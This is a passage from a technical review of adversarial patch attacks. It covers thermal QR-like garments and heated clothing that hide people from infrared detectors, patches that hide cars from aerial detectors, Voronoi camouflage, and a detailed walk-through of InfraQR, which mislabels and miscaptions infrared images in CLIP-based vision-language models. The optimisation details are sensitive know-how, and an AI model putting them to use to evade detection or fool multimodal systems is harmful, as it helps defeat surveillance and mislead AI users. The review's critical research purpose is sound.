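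| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

Random noise reduced the detector's recall by about 13 points, and the best optimised patch reduced it by another 61. The choice of objective affected recall almost as much as whether the patch was optimised at all. Patches that targeted the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one came to resemble a teddy bear to both the detector and human viewers.

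These figures come from edited image files, although they often appear in discussions of physical attacks. Thys and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They reported that it generally worked well if the person held it in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. The cardboard patch that had an 18% success rate in the T-shirt experiment came from this work.

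### A thermal "QR code"

The physical attack most similar to a QR-like pattern is a garment designed to fool vision models that use thermal cameras, described in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022). Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so a warm body stands out against a cooler background and ink has little effect. The researchers instead used aerogel, a very light insulating material that makes the areas it covers look cooler. The pattern looks like a QR code because each area either has insulation or does not, which gives it only two values. It does not copy a QR code's corner squares or contain a message.

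A patch on the chest would not help a wearer who turned around, so Zhu and colleagues optimised a square of cells that repeats in every direction, like wallpaper. In each round, the software took a random crop 10 to 30 cells across from the repeating pattern, deformed it to imitate clothing, and placed it on people in thermal images. A pattern that works under all these crops can cover a whole garment and work whichever part the camera sees.

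The study's controls make it unusually informative. Zhu and colleagues first compared the optimised pattern with a random two-valued pattern and a blank one in image files. They then manufactured garments and filmed people wearing them, using fully insulated clothing as the physical equivalent of the blank pattern. The table shows the fall in the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3, a later version of the same detector.

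| Pattern | Fall in AP, image files | Fall in AP, worn and filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | Not applicable | 4.0% |
| Blank | 30.1% | 22.8% |
| Random "QR code" | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| Optimised "QR code" | 87.7% | 64.6% |

Subtracting each row from the next shows what each change contributes. In image files, replacing the blank pattern with random cells adds 27.8 points, about as much as the 29.8 added by then optimising the cells. On a worn garment, random cells add only 5.5 points to the effect of full insulation, while optimisation adds 36.3. The filmed results therefore give much less support than the digital ones to the idea that any QR-like pattern is quite disruptive.

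Almost all of the shrinkage comes from the random pattern. Its effect fell by 29.6 points between the two tests, while the blank's fell by 7.3. The most likely reason is that the borders between cells become less distinct on a real garment, as heat spreads sideways and folds bend or hide parts of the grid. The blank garment has no such borders. The optimised pattern does, but the software selected it, unlike the random one, for surviving crops and deformations. Chance may also play a part, because a manufactured random garment has only one of a vast number of possible patterns.

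The two tests were scored differently, which complicates the comparison. The digital test used the detector's own detections on the unaltered images as the correct answers, as Thys and colleagues did. Those detections can include people the detector only just found, and a slight disturbance is enough to lose them. For the filmed test, the researchers labelled the people by hand. The detector did well on people in ordinary clothing, which suggests that they were easy to find, so a weak pattern was less likely to hide them. In the digital test, random cells had also already removed 57.9 points, leaving at most 42.1 for optimisation to add, which may be why its contribution looks larger on the real garment.

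Neither test compares the grid with a free-pixel pattern. Only the comparison between random cells and full insulation bears on the effect of structure, and the difference between those two nearly disappeared in physical testing.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the repeating square and got the best result with 20 by 20 cells. This may reflect a good match between the square and the crops rather than an ideal complexity for a QR-like pattern, because they appear to have used the same crops, 10 to 30 cells across, for every grid size. With a repeating square of 10 by 10 cells, every crop would contain at least one full set of cells, and most would contain repeats. With 40 by 40, even the largest crop would show only 900 of the 1,600 cells, or 56%. A 20 by 20 square falls in between, and about half of the crops would show all of it. Testing whether 20 by 20 is ideal would require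 changing the crop range along with the grid.

A follow-up from the same group, *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes*, replaced insulation with flexible carbon-fibre heaters. Optimised heater positions lowered YOLOv3's AP by 66.33% in image files and 43.95% in the physical test, while random positions lowered it by 31.33% and 19.21%. Both patterns lost between a third and two fifths of their effect in the physical test. The collapse of the random "QR code" in the earlier study therefore does not apply to random patterns in general, and may depend on the material and on how finely the pattern divides the body. In both studies, the optimised garment was more than twice as effective as the random one when people wore it.

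The group has since moved from people to vehicles. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a 3D model to design stickers meant to hide a real car from infrared detectors at various viewing angles.

### Patches seen from the air

Cars seen from a drone or a tall building occupy few pixels, so an attacker has less room for detail. Woo and Lee compared a patch on the roof with strips laid around the car, optimising the pixels of both freely against YOLOv3. The table shows their digital results for a street scene. Only some of the patches were trained with simulated weather such as rain, snow and fog.

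| Patch | Reduction in objectness | AP with patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 56.22% |
| Roof, random | 29.06% | 20.01% |
| Roof, optimised | 72.59% | 5.98% |
| Roof, optimised with weather | 53.76% | 4.10% |
| Strips, random | 20.65% | 27.28% |
| Strips, optimised | 85.51% | 7.46% |
| Strips, optimised with weather | 79.37% | 4.93% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the strips are the strongest digital attack and that training with weather effects does not help. Both conclusions follow from the objectness scores, but AP supports the opposite. AP is lower with the roof patch than with the strips, and lower with patches trained with weather effects than with those trained without them. This also holds when the test images have weather effects.

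They also attribute the loss of performance mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to the presence of a patch. The AP results for the roof patch do not support this. Random noise on the roof reduced AP from 56% to 20%, which is 36 of the 50 points that the optimised patch removed. Covering part of a tiny car with almost anything makes it hard to detect, and without the random control, the whole drop would have appeared to come from the attack.

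The paper's results for printed patches come from an earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The paper's table cites that study, and the scores and frame totals match exactly. Du and colleagues filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 metres. They divided the average objectness score with a patch by the average score without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

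In the street, the roof patches lowered the ratio to between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The strips lowered it only to 0.43 for a grey car and 0.75 for a white one, although they had reduced objectness more than the roof patches in the digital test. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which is perfect in an edited image but not on a real road, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. In the car park, the ratios for roof patches ranged from 0.21 for a blue car in the shade to 0.75 for a white one in the sun. Each car there was tested in only one lighting condition, so the effects of the car and the light cannot be separated.

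Du and colleagues printed only optimised patches. Their random patches reduced objectness by 22% to 51% in ordinary digital images, but they did not print any random patches, so there is no way to tell how much of the physical effect came from optimisation. The thermal garment study is the better experiment on this point.

### Camouflage made of Voronoi cells

The most recent structured design, from *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (Bayer et al., 2026), replaces the square grid with angular patches of flat colour called Voronoi cells. The method scatters 256 points, called seeds, over a square and gives each a colour from a fixed camouflage palette. Every pixel takes the colour of its nearest seed. The software can move the seeds but not change their colours, so a pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 512 adjustable values (two coordinates per seed), compared with 196,608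 for a colour patch whose pixels can all vary independently.

A strict nearest-seed rule has no useful gradient, because moving a seed slightly leaves most pixels exactly as they were. Bayer and colleagues soften it by mixing the seeds' colours with weights that fall off steeply with distance d:

weight of seed i = exp(−dᵢ / τ) / sum over all seeds k of exp(−dₖ / τ)

They set τ to 0.001. If the two nearest seeds to a pixel are 0.100 and 0.103 of the pattern's width away, the nearer one gets about 95% of the weight and the other about 5%. Colours mix only in a thin strip along each border, but that is enough for the software to calculate which way to move the seeds. The method needs no penalty for total variation or invalid colours because flat areas and permitted colours are built into it.

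An earlier paper, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), also built camouflage from Voronoi diagrams. It used the Gumbel-softmax, which lets gradients pass through a choice among fixed options, and replaced flat warping with deformable 3D models of clothes.

Bayer and colleagues compared each optimised pattern with random Voronoi patterns in the same colours, which holds structure constant. They measured average precision (AP), averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. When they pasted the patterns as squares onto people in ordinary photographs, a YOLOv10 detector's AP was 0.45 with random patterns and 0.39 to 0.42 with optimised ones. When the patterns covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, AP was 0.59 to 0.70 with random patterns and 0.26 to 0.29 with optimised ones.

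Covering more of the body is not enough to explain this. Patterns optimised as pasted squares lowered AP by only 0.06 to 0.08 when the researchers used them as clothing on new backgrounds, against 0.35 to 0.51 for patterns optimised as clothing. And the clothing patterns did little as pasted squares, lowering AP by 0.04 to 0.07. The seeds have to suit the way the pattern will appear, which is the lesson of expectation over transformation again. (The smaller training set for the pasted squares may also have held those patterns back.)

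Patterns optimised on one detector also worked on others in the YOLO family, lowering AP by about 0.37 on average compared with random patterns. The mean drop ranged from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s. These detectors are closely related, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

The camouflage was vulnerable to changes in colour. When Bayer and colleagues kept the seeds but changed the palette, the patterns performed about as poorly as random ones, so the geometry had no adversarial effect independent of colour. Changing a single colour did less harm, but lightening one dark green still raised AP by about 0.17, roughly half of what optimisation had gained with that palette. Dyes, sunlight and cameras all shift colours, usually several at once. Bayer and colleagues have not yet printed the camouflage, and they leave colour calibration and physical tests to future work.

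## InfraQR: a QR-like attack step by step

Like the Voronoi camouflage, InfraQR exists only in image files. Its three corner squares make it look more like a QR code than the thermal garment did. It attacks models that classify and describe infrared images. Li and colleagues designed it to test whether a small patch at the edge of an image can change the label a model gives to an object elsewhere in the image.

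The attack makes a new patch for every image. It requires the weights of a CLIP-style model, the image's correct label and the other possible labels. It first picks a position on the image's border, then adjusts the patch's cells until the model mislabels the image.

### The grid

The pattern is a grid of 21 by 21 cells, the size of the smallest standard QR code. Three fixed anchors of 7 by 7 cells, one in every corner except the bottom right, take up 147 of the 441 cells. The software can set the other 294 cells, including the 86 that a real code of this size would reserve for timing marks, format information and the gaps around its corner squares. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, kept the timing and format areas fixed in their thermal trigger.

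The software doesn't adjust the brightness of a free cell directly, because an update could push it below 0 or above 1. Instead, each cell has an underlying variable z that can be any number, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts it into a brightness:

brightness = 1 / (1 + exp(−15 × z))

When z is 0, the cell is mid-grey, with a brightness of 0.50. The brightness rises to 0.82 at z = 0.1, 0.95 at 0.2 and 0.99 at 0.3. Negative values darken the cell by the same amounts. The factor of 15 makes the curve steep; without it, a z of 0.3 would give a brightness of only 0.57.

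The drawback of a steep curve is that it flattens out quickly on both sides. At mid-grey, a small change in z changes the brightness by 3.75 times as much, but at a brightness of 0.99 the ratio is only about 0.16. A cell that is already nearly white therefore responds weakly to the gradient, even if it should be black. To avoid starting on the flat parts of the curve, Li and colleagues draw the initial values of z from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so about two thirds of the free cells start with a brightness between 0.46 and 0.54.

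### From cells to pixels

The default patch is 37 pixels wide, about a sixth of the width of a 224-pixel image. The software enlarges the grid with nearest-neighbour resizing, which gives each pixel the value of the closest cell, so the borders between cells stay sharp.

But 37 pixels do not divide evenly among 21 cells, so 16 of the 21 columns are two pixels wide and five are one pixel wide. The rows are divided the same way. This turns 256 cells into squares of four pixels, 160 into pairs of pixels and 25 into single pixels. It also slightly distorts the anchors. A line through the middle of one might cross bands of 2, 2, 5, 2 and 2 pixels, instead of bands in the exact ratio 1:1:3:1:1.

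The patch covers 1,369 pixels, or 2.7% of the image. The software copies the grey values into all three colour channels and overwrites the pixels underneath, as in the patch equation.

Three of the four encoders that Li and colleagues attacked cut the image into 14-pixel squares, making 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. A patch against the border always spans three tokens in the direction away from the border and three or four along it, depending on its position, so it touches 9 or 12 tokens. Each token covers about 8 by 8 cells. The anchors, the corner squares that catch a person's eye, are each about 12 pixels wide, which is smaller than a token. The network mixes all the pixels in a token together in its first step, so it doesn't receive the anchors as separate objects.

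### Choosing a position with a grey square

Before optimising any cells, the software chooses where the patch will go. It tries five evenly spaced positions along each side of the image, which gives 16 distinct positions because neighbouring sides share corners. At each one, it inserts a plain grey square of brightness 0.5 and computes the similarity between the image and its correct label. It keeps the position where this similarity is lowest. The search needs no gradients, and the position stays fixed from then on.

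The grey-square test measures how much covering a position harms the model's performance, which may differ from how well an optimised pattern would work there. InfraPatch, the free-pixel attack on infrared models, tests positions more directly. According to Hu and colleagues, it optimises a patch for ten rounds at each of up to five random positions, stopping if one succeeds and otherwise continuing from the most promising position. Compared with optimising at a single random position, this raised the success rate by 6.67 percentage points on CLIP and by 10.33 on the captioning model BLIP-2. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the search allowed up to 340 updates instead of 300. Li and colleagues did not compare their chosen positions with random ones, so the grey square's contribution to InfraQR is unknown.

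### Pushing another label ahead

Here CLIP's sentence for each label is "a thermal photo of a {category}". The attack only has to move some other label into first place. Its main loss is the lead that the correct label still has:

ranking loss = max(0, similarity to the correct label − highest similarity to any other label)

Suppose an image of a dog has a similarity score of 0.27 with the sentence for "dog" and 0.24 with the sentence for "cat", the closest competitor. The loss is the difference, 0.03. The software can lower it by reducing the score for "dog" or raising the score for "cat". If "horse" overtakes "cat", the software starts to raise the score for "horse" instead. Because the attack is untargeted, it succeeds once any other label passes "dog", which brings the loss to 0.

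Li and colleagues add a small penalty that pushes the free cells towards black or white. The software then computes the gradient of the total loss with respect to each z and updates all 294 with Adam, a standard optimisation method. Adam scales each variable's step by the size of its recent gradients, so the first steps are all close to the learning rate of 0.03. A cell that moves in the same direction every round can go from mid-grey to 0.99 in about ten rounds. The limit of 1,000 rounds therefore gives most cells ample time to change.

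At the start of each round, before any update, the software checks the model's label and stops if the label is wrong. An image therefore counts as a success without any optimisation if the anchors and nearly grey cells alone change its label. Li and colleagues do not report how many images needed no optimisation or how many rounds the others took. After the loop ends, the software rebuilds the patch from the final values and runs the model once more, and only this last result counts. For images that used all 1,000 rounds, this is the only check after the final update.

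Because InfraQR stops at the first success, the finished patch may also push the image only just past the point where the label changes. InfraPatch is stricter and counts a classification attack as successful only when the target label leads by a margin of 0.02. InfraQR's rule saves time and is enough for a test on the same encoder, but a narrow lead could easily disappear when a different model processes the image.

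### The infrared benchmark

Li and colleagues tested classification on 300 images, ten for each of 30 categories, from a collection they call Infrared-Image-Instruct-12K. A vision-language model selected the images that best matched each category, and the researchers checked the selection by hand.

InfraQR's images are probably synthetic rather than taken by a thermal camera. They appear to come from a dataset with 12,000 infrared instructions described in *Infrared-LLaVA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used software to translate ordinary photographs into an infrared style. *Infrared-LLaVA* used real infrared images for its own test set of 22,655 questions, and *IRGPT* (2025) also based its model and benchmark on real ones.

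They are also unusually easy to classify. OpenAI's CLIP encoder labelled 98.67% of them correctly before the attack. In the InfraPatch study, the same type of encoder, choosing among the same number of categories, correctly labelled 165 of 300 synthetic infrared images, or 55%. The two studies used different images, so the gap may have several causes, but selecting the clearest examples must be one of them. That selection arguably makes the attack's success more impressive, since a clear picture should be harder to mislabel, but it also makes the benchmark less representative of what an infrared camera records at night.

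### Classification results

The other three encoders are related to CLIP but were trained by different groups. Each encoder was tested on patches made with its own gradients, so all four results are white-box.

| Encoder | Accuracy before | Accuracy with InfraQR | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 98.67% | 0.70% | 97.97 |
| OpenCLIP | 96.00% | 3.64% | 92.36 |
| MetaCLIP | 96.67% | 10.81% | 85.86 |
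| EVA-CLIP | 98.33% | 62.40% | 35.93 |

A patch covering less than 3% of the image made three of the encoders almost useless on this benchmark. OpenAI CLIP did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time with 30 labels, because the attack specifically rules out the correct label.

EVA-CLIP was much more robust, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. It doesn't seem to be the most robust of the four in general. When Hu and colleagues tested their universal curved-grid patch on the same four types of encoder, the patch had its lowest success rate on MetaCLIP, at 34.33%, compared with 48.00% on EVA-CLIP. OpenAI CLIP was the most vulnerable in both studies.

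Li and colleagues conclude that InfraQR works without hiding the object, but their position search may sometimes place the patch over part of it. A grey square lowers the correct label's similarity most where it covers something the model relies on, so if an object extends to the border, the search will tend to put the patch on top of it. They do not report how often this happened. Hiding part of the object is still unlikely to explain most of the effect, because three older infrared patterns, placed at the same positions, lowered OpenAI CLIP's accuracy by only 1.69 to 11.82 points. These patterns are an imperfect control for occlusion, since their blocks, curves or grid lines may leave more of the background visible.

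### Changing the settings

Li and colleagues also varied the attack's settings one at a time and measured the attack success rate (ASR). Their percentages are consistent with an ASR calculated over 296 eligible images, the number that OpenAI CLIP labelled correctly before the attack.

The ASR was 89.53% with 250 rounds of optimisation and 97.97% with 1,500, and most of the gain came before round 1,000. Learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03 worked well, but 0.05 lowered the ASR to 90.88%. The steep sigmoid may be partly responsible for this drop. At a learning rate of 0.05, a single early step can move a cell from 0.50 to 0.68, and a few more can leave it stuck near black or white before the optimiser finds a good pattern.

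Enlarging the patch from a sixth to a quarter of the image's width raised the ASR to 99.32%. The larger patch is 56 pixels wide and covers 6.25% of the image, more than twice the default area.

One of these figures conflicts with the main result. An ASR of 97.97% at 1,500 rounds means that 290 of the 296 images changed label. The main test used only 1,000 rounds, but its accuracy of 0.70% means that about two images in 300 kept their correct label, which implies an ASR of about 99%. The loop stops as soon as the label changes, so more rounds cannot undo a success. With the same settings and random seed, the ASR at 1,500 rounds should be at least as high as at 1,000.

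The number 97.97 is also exactly the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, in the main test. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have entered the drop where the ASR belonged. There is a smaller oddity too: none of the four accuracies measured under attack corresponds to a whole number of images out of 300. (Two correct images would be 0.67% and three would be 1.00%, but neither gives 0.70%.)

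OpenAI CLIP fails almost completely whichever figure is right, but the discrepancy matters more for judging the effect of patch size. The larger patch's ASR of 99.32% is an improvement on 97.97%. If the smaller patch instead reached about 99%, as the main test implies, the extra area added almost nothing.

Every experiment used a single random seed, so the paper doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. The ablations show how to tune InfraQR, but none of them removes the anchors or replaces the grid with free pixels, so they don't show whether its resemblance to a QR code helps the attack.

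### From labels to captions

Li and colleagues then gave the altered images to captioning models without optimising them further. GPT-5.4 compared each new caption with the same model's caption for the unaltered image and scored how well their meanings matched. The unaltered image scores 100 by definition. The table shows how far the score fell with InfraQR and with the most effective of the three older patterns.

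| Captioning model | Encoder used for the attack | Fall with InfraQR | Fall with best older pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 23.04 | 18.41 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | OpenAI CLIP | 33.03 | 33.45 |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP | 24.70 | 23.47 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L version) | OpenAI CLIP | 16.52 | 11.82 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 13.07 | 12.72 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 7.50 | 8.24 |

InfraQR caused the largest fall in four of the six cases, but its lead over the best older pattern was never more than 4.7 points. Its lead in classification was much larger. On OpenAI CLIP, it lowered accuracy by 97.97 points, compared with 11.82 for the best older pattern. How well a patch changes labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much it affects captions.

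The weaker transfer has several plausible explanations, though Li and colleagues tested none of them. The attack optimised only CLIP's summary embedding, not the many tokens that captioning models typically use, and the early stop may have left even that embedding only slightly changed. Image size could also matter. LLaVA-1.5 takes images 336 pixels wide in the InfraPatch study, so software would have to enlarge InfraQR's 224-pixel images first. Enlarging them would move the cells relative to the token squares and, depending on the resizing method, could blur cells less than two pixels wide.

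The scores also need a baseline. Any difference from the original caption can lower the score, even an accurate mention of the square at the edge of the picture. A test with a plain grey square in the same place would have shown how much of the drop comes from adding something visible.

Li and colleagues never queried the captioning models while making the patches, but for each model they used a surrogate of the same kind as its image encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes the general strategy, in which an attacker uses a publicly available encoder to prepare an image, then uses that image against any system built on the encoder. The InfraQR results are therefore evidence that the attack transfers from labelling to captioning between closely related systems, but they provide little evidence about models with unfamiliar encoders.

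### Attacking answers to questions

For visual question answering, Li and colleagues changed the loss. The attacker now knows the question and its correct answer, and a template combines them into a sentence that CLIP can compare with the image. For instance, "How many people are there?" and the answer "two" might become "a thermal photo of two people". Where the type of question allows it, the software also builds sentences for plausible wrong answers, such as "a thermal photo of three people". The loss is then:

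question loss = similarity to the correct sentence − highest similarity to any wrong sentence

If there are no reliable wrong answers, the software lowers the similarity to the correct sentence. The penalty that favours black and white cells stays the same.

Unlike the ranking loss, this loss can fall below zero. If the correct sentence scores 0.25 and a wrong one 0.28, the loss is −0.03, and widening the gap to 0.10 lowers it to −0.10. The software can therefore keep reducing the loss after a wrong sentence outscores the correct one, which could help the patch work on other models.

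The test questions all had short answers that could be checked. Li and colleagues kept 295 of 1,430 candidates: 117 yes-or-no questions, 74 about counting, 61 about object category and 43 about location. They set aside 59 for validation and reported results on the other 236. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was correct.

| Answering model | Encoder used for the attack | Correct before | Correct with InfraQR | Drop in points |
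|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 68.9% | 52.9% | 16.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | OpenAI CLIP | 65.2% | 48.9% | 16.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP | 64.8% | 50.9% | 13.9 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L version) | OpenAI CLIP | 60.8% | 49.7% | 11.1 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 61.1% | 45.8% | 15.3 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 63.2% | 46.6% | 16.6 |

InfraQR lowered accuracy by 11.1 to 16.6 points, or roughly 26 to 39 of the 236 questions. The best older pattern lowered it by 3.2 to 10.2 points, depending on the model. InfraQR lowered accuracy more than the older patterns on all six models, and its lead was wider than it was for captions.

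This effect is real but much smaller than the collapse in classification. The models still answered about half of the questions correctly, though some of those answers could be lucky guesses, because about 40% of the full question set had only two possible answers. The two models attacked through EVA-CLIP lost about as much accuracy as the others, although EVA-CLIP had been by far the hardest encoder to fool in the classification test. The different loss function may explain this, but the experiment also changed the task and the questions about the images, so the cause is unclear.

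This setup also gives the attacker a considerable advantage, because the patch is made for one image and one question. In practice, an attacker would have to know in advance what a user was going to ask.

### An attack on image files

Li and colleagues state that InfraQR is a digital attack. They do not claim that the pattern would scan as a QR code or survive printing, display on a screen, sensor noise or a change of viewpoint. They leave physical versions and defences against them to future work.

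The attack would probably be hard to carry out outside an image file. The optimisation does not use expectation over transformation, the cells are less than two pixels wide, and for an infrared camera the pattern would have to be made of differences in heat instead of exact grey values.

Placing the patch at the edge of the image is also harder in a physical attack. A digital attacker can put the patch in the same corner of every picture, but a physical object stays in the corner of the frame only if neither it nor the camera moves. That might hold for a surveillance camera fixed to a wall, but not for one on a car or a drone.

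## Near-binary cells and binary regularisation

InfraQR tends to leave its free cells close to black or white, partly because of binary regularisation, a small penalty on greys. The model's gradients can also push cells towards extreme values, as can the steep sigmoid combined with Adam. With InfraQR's settings, the penalty may well be the weakest of these influences.

### When black and white beat grey

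Take a patch of four mid-grey cells and an attack score that rises as the model gets closer to a mistake. Each cell's gradient gives the change in the score per unit of brightness. If the score is roughly linear in the cell values, then:

change in score = sum over cells of (gradient × change in brightness)

The score is highest when cells with positive gradients are set to 1 and cells with negative gradients are set to 0. If the gradients are 0.3, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.2, the best pattern is 1, 0, 1, 0. Moving each cell from 0.5 to these values raises the score by 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.325. A grey cell is never better than both extremes, however small its gradient. The Fast Gradient Sign Method works the same way for faint perturbations, moving each pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.

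The reasoning is less safe for patches, because a gradient measured at mid-grey describes only small changes, and a cell that goes to black or white moves by half of the whole range. Over that distance, the score may not change linearly. For example, if an attack works partly by hiding the border between a cell and a grey background, the best brightness is the background's grey, and both black and white are worse.

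Cells can also interact. Let the score for two cells a and b be 0.6a + 0.6b − ab. At mid-grey the score is 0.35 and both gradients are +0.1, so the sign rule makes both cells white, which lowers the score to 0.2. The best choice is one white cell and one black, which scores 0.6. The best pattern is still at the extremes because the score is linear in each cell when the other is fixed. Interactions like this can lead the attacker to choose the wrong extreme, whereas curvature within a single cell can make grey the best value.

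Saturation removes the pressure altogether. Once InfraQR's ranking loss reaches zero, the attack has no reason to move any cell further.

### The penalty and its gradient

The penalty is the average, over the 294 free cells, of

P × (1 − P)

where P is the cell's brightness. It is 0 for a black or white cell and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at mid-grey. A cell at 0.9 contributes 0.09 and one at 0.99 about 0.01.

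The software adjusts each cell's underlying variable z, so the slope that matters is the one with respect to z. The slope of P − P² with respect to P is 1 − 2P. The slope of the sigmoid, with its factor of 15, is 15 × P × (1 − P). Multiplying the two and dividing by the number of cells gives:

slope of the penalty = 15 × P × (1 − P) × (1 − 2P) / 294

The penalty does not push a cell whose brightness is exactly 0 (black), 0.5 (mid-grey) or 1 (white). It gently pushes cells slightly above 0.5 towards white and cells slightly below 0.5 towards black. The push is strongest at a brightness of about 0.79 (or 0.21 on the dark side) and fades towards 0 and 1. At 0.60 it is half as strong as at its peak, and at 0.99 it is a tenth as strong.

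The penalty therefore only pushes each cell towards black or white, whichever is already closer. If it were the only term in the loss, the cells' random starting values would determine their final colours, and the result would be a random black and white grid.

The penalty is also weak at the weight of 0.01 that Li and colleagues chose. With every cell at mid-grey, it adds only 0.0025 to the loss, whereas the dog label led the cat label by 0.03 in the earlier example. Roughly, if moving all 294 cells by 0.5 is just enough to close that lead, the average cell changes the lead by 0.03 / 147, or about 0.0002 per unit of brightness. The penalty's slope for each cell is at most 0.01 / 294, or about 0.00003. For the average cell, the slope of the attack loss would therefore be about six times the penalty's maximum slope.

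The penalty can still determine whether a cell becomes black or white when that cell hardly affects the model's output. Adam will update such a cell at close to the full learning rate even if its only gradient is a tiny one from the penalty. Some of the black and white cells in a finished patch may therefore contribute nothing to fooling the model.

### Binarising without a penalty

With InfraQR's settings, Adam can take a cell from mid-grey to 0.99 in about ten rounds. It needs no penalty for this, as the simplified formula for its step shows:

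step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

If the gradient is steady, the fraction is +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. After n rounds, a cell on its way from mid-grey to white therefore has z = 0.03n, and its brightness is:

brightness after n rounds = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.45 × n))

This gives 0.61 after one round, 0.79 after three and 0.90 after five. The penalty appears nowhere in the calculation.

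Assuming a steady gradient with respect to z is slightly optimistic, because if the gradient with respect to brightness stays constant, the gradient with respect to z shrinks as the sigmoid flattens. Adam only partly compensates, since its average of squared gradients changes slowly, so the steps still get shorter. With Adam's standard settings, the cell reaches about 0.98 after ten rounds and 0.99 after twelve.

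Plain gradient descent moves each cell by the learning rate times the gradient. With the rough gradient of 0.0002 from above, a mid-grey cell would move by about 0.00002 per round and would need more than ten thousand rounds to reach the z of 0.3 that Adam reaches in ten. A cell's brightness after 1,000 rounds therefore depends heavily on the optimiser.

Cells can stay grey for two reasons. If the gradient keeps changing sign, Adam's average gradient stays small and the cell's value fluctuates around the middle. The attack may also end too soon, because InfraQR stops at the first wrong label. If that happens after three updates, few free cells will have risen above 0.8 or fallen below 0.2. The images that are easiest to attack may therefore have the greyest patches. Li and colleagues do not report what share of the cells ended up near black or white, so it is unclear how close to binary the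 "near-binary" cells are.

### What the penalty buys

When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the attack success rate remained high, so the penalty does not appear to be necessary for the attack. Raising its weight to 0.1, ten times the default, lowered the rate to 88.18%, which matches 261 of the 296 eligible images.

The rough calculation suggests why. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty's slope can reach 0.00034 per unit of brightness, which is more than the attack's slope of 0.0002 for an average cell. Suppose a cell has reached 0.95, and then changes elsewhere in the patch make black the better choice. The penalty still pushes the cell towards white with a slope of about 0.0003, so an average push towards black from the attack can't bring it back. At the default weight, the attack's push would easily exceed the penalty's.

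In an image file, grey cells are as easy to produce as black ones, so restricting a pattern to black and white mainly makes it look like a QR code. Binary cells are more useful when someone has to make the pattern physically, because a material such as the aerogel in a thermal garment cannot be applied in half a layer.

### The rounding gap

A nearly black-and-white pattern must be rounded to exactly black and white before anyone can make it from two materials. The rounding gap is the attack strength lost in this rounding. Li and colleagues do their final check without rounding, using the same continuous values as the optimisation. OpenAI CLIP's accuracy of 0.70% is therefore a result for patches that may contain greys, and InfraQR's rounding gap is unknown. Measuring it would take little computation, since it only requires rounding every free cell at 0.5 and running the classifier on the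 300 images again.

The gap could even be negative. In the linear example, the pattern 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 gains 0.26 over mid-grey, and rounding adds the missing 0.065. Rounding helps when cells are still moving towards the correct extreme, but it does damage when grey is the best value for a cell or when several cells balance one another. InfraQR also stops early, so a patch that has only just changed the label may fail if rounding weakens it even slightly.

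Lithography, which prints circuits on silicon chips, offers better evidence. Light passes through a mask with clear and opaque areas, a lens blurs the light, and a light-sensitive coating keeps a pattern wherever the light exceeds a threshold. The designer wants a mask that produces the right circuit after the blur. As in a patch attack, software uses gradients to adjust the input to a fixed, known process, and the finished input must have only two values.

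Poonawala and Milanfar (2007), in *Mask Design for Optical Microlithography*, measured the effect of rounding by simulating the lithography process and counting the pixels of the printed circuit that differed from the target. They controlled each mask pixel through an angle, with a value of (1 + cos(angle)) / 2, which keeps it between 0 and 1 much as InfraQR's sigmoid does. They also tried adjusting the pixel values directly while keeping them within the same limits.

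| Mask | Wrong pixels before rounding | Wrong pixels after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Complex circuit, cosine mapping, no penalty | 1 | 18 |
| Complex circuit, cosine mapping, penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Simpler circuit, no mapping, no penalty | 4 | 40 |

Using the complex circuit's own shape as the mask gave a baseline of 447 wrong pixels. Rounding lost only a small part of the improvement over this baseline, but 18 wrong pixels could still matter in a circuit. The penalty removed almost all of this loss, even though the penalised mask was rounded at 0.5, while the masks without the penalty used the best threshold found by a search.

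The comparison does not fully isolate the penalty's effect, because the penalised run also took steps three times as large over the same 200 rounds. The larger steps alone could have pushed more pixels to the extremes.

The mask from the run without the cosine mapping had much the same structure but was much greyer. Poonawala and Milanfar attribute the difference to the cosine, which favours values near the ends of the range. This supports the idea that a mapping with flat ends, such as InfraQR's sigmoid, helps to binarise the values. It also shows that optimisation alone does not always drive values to the extremes.

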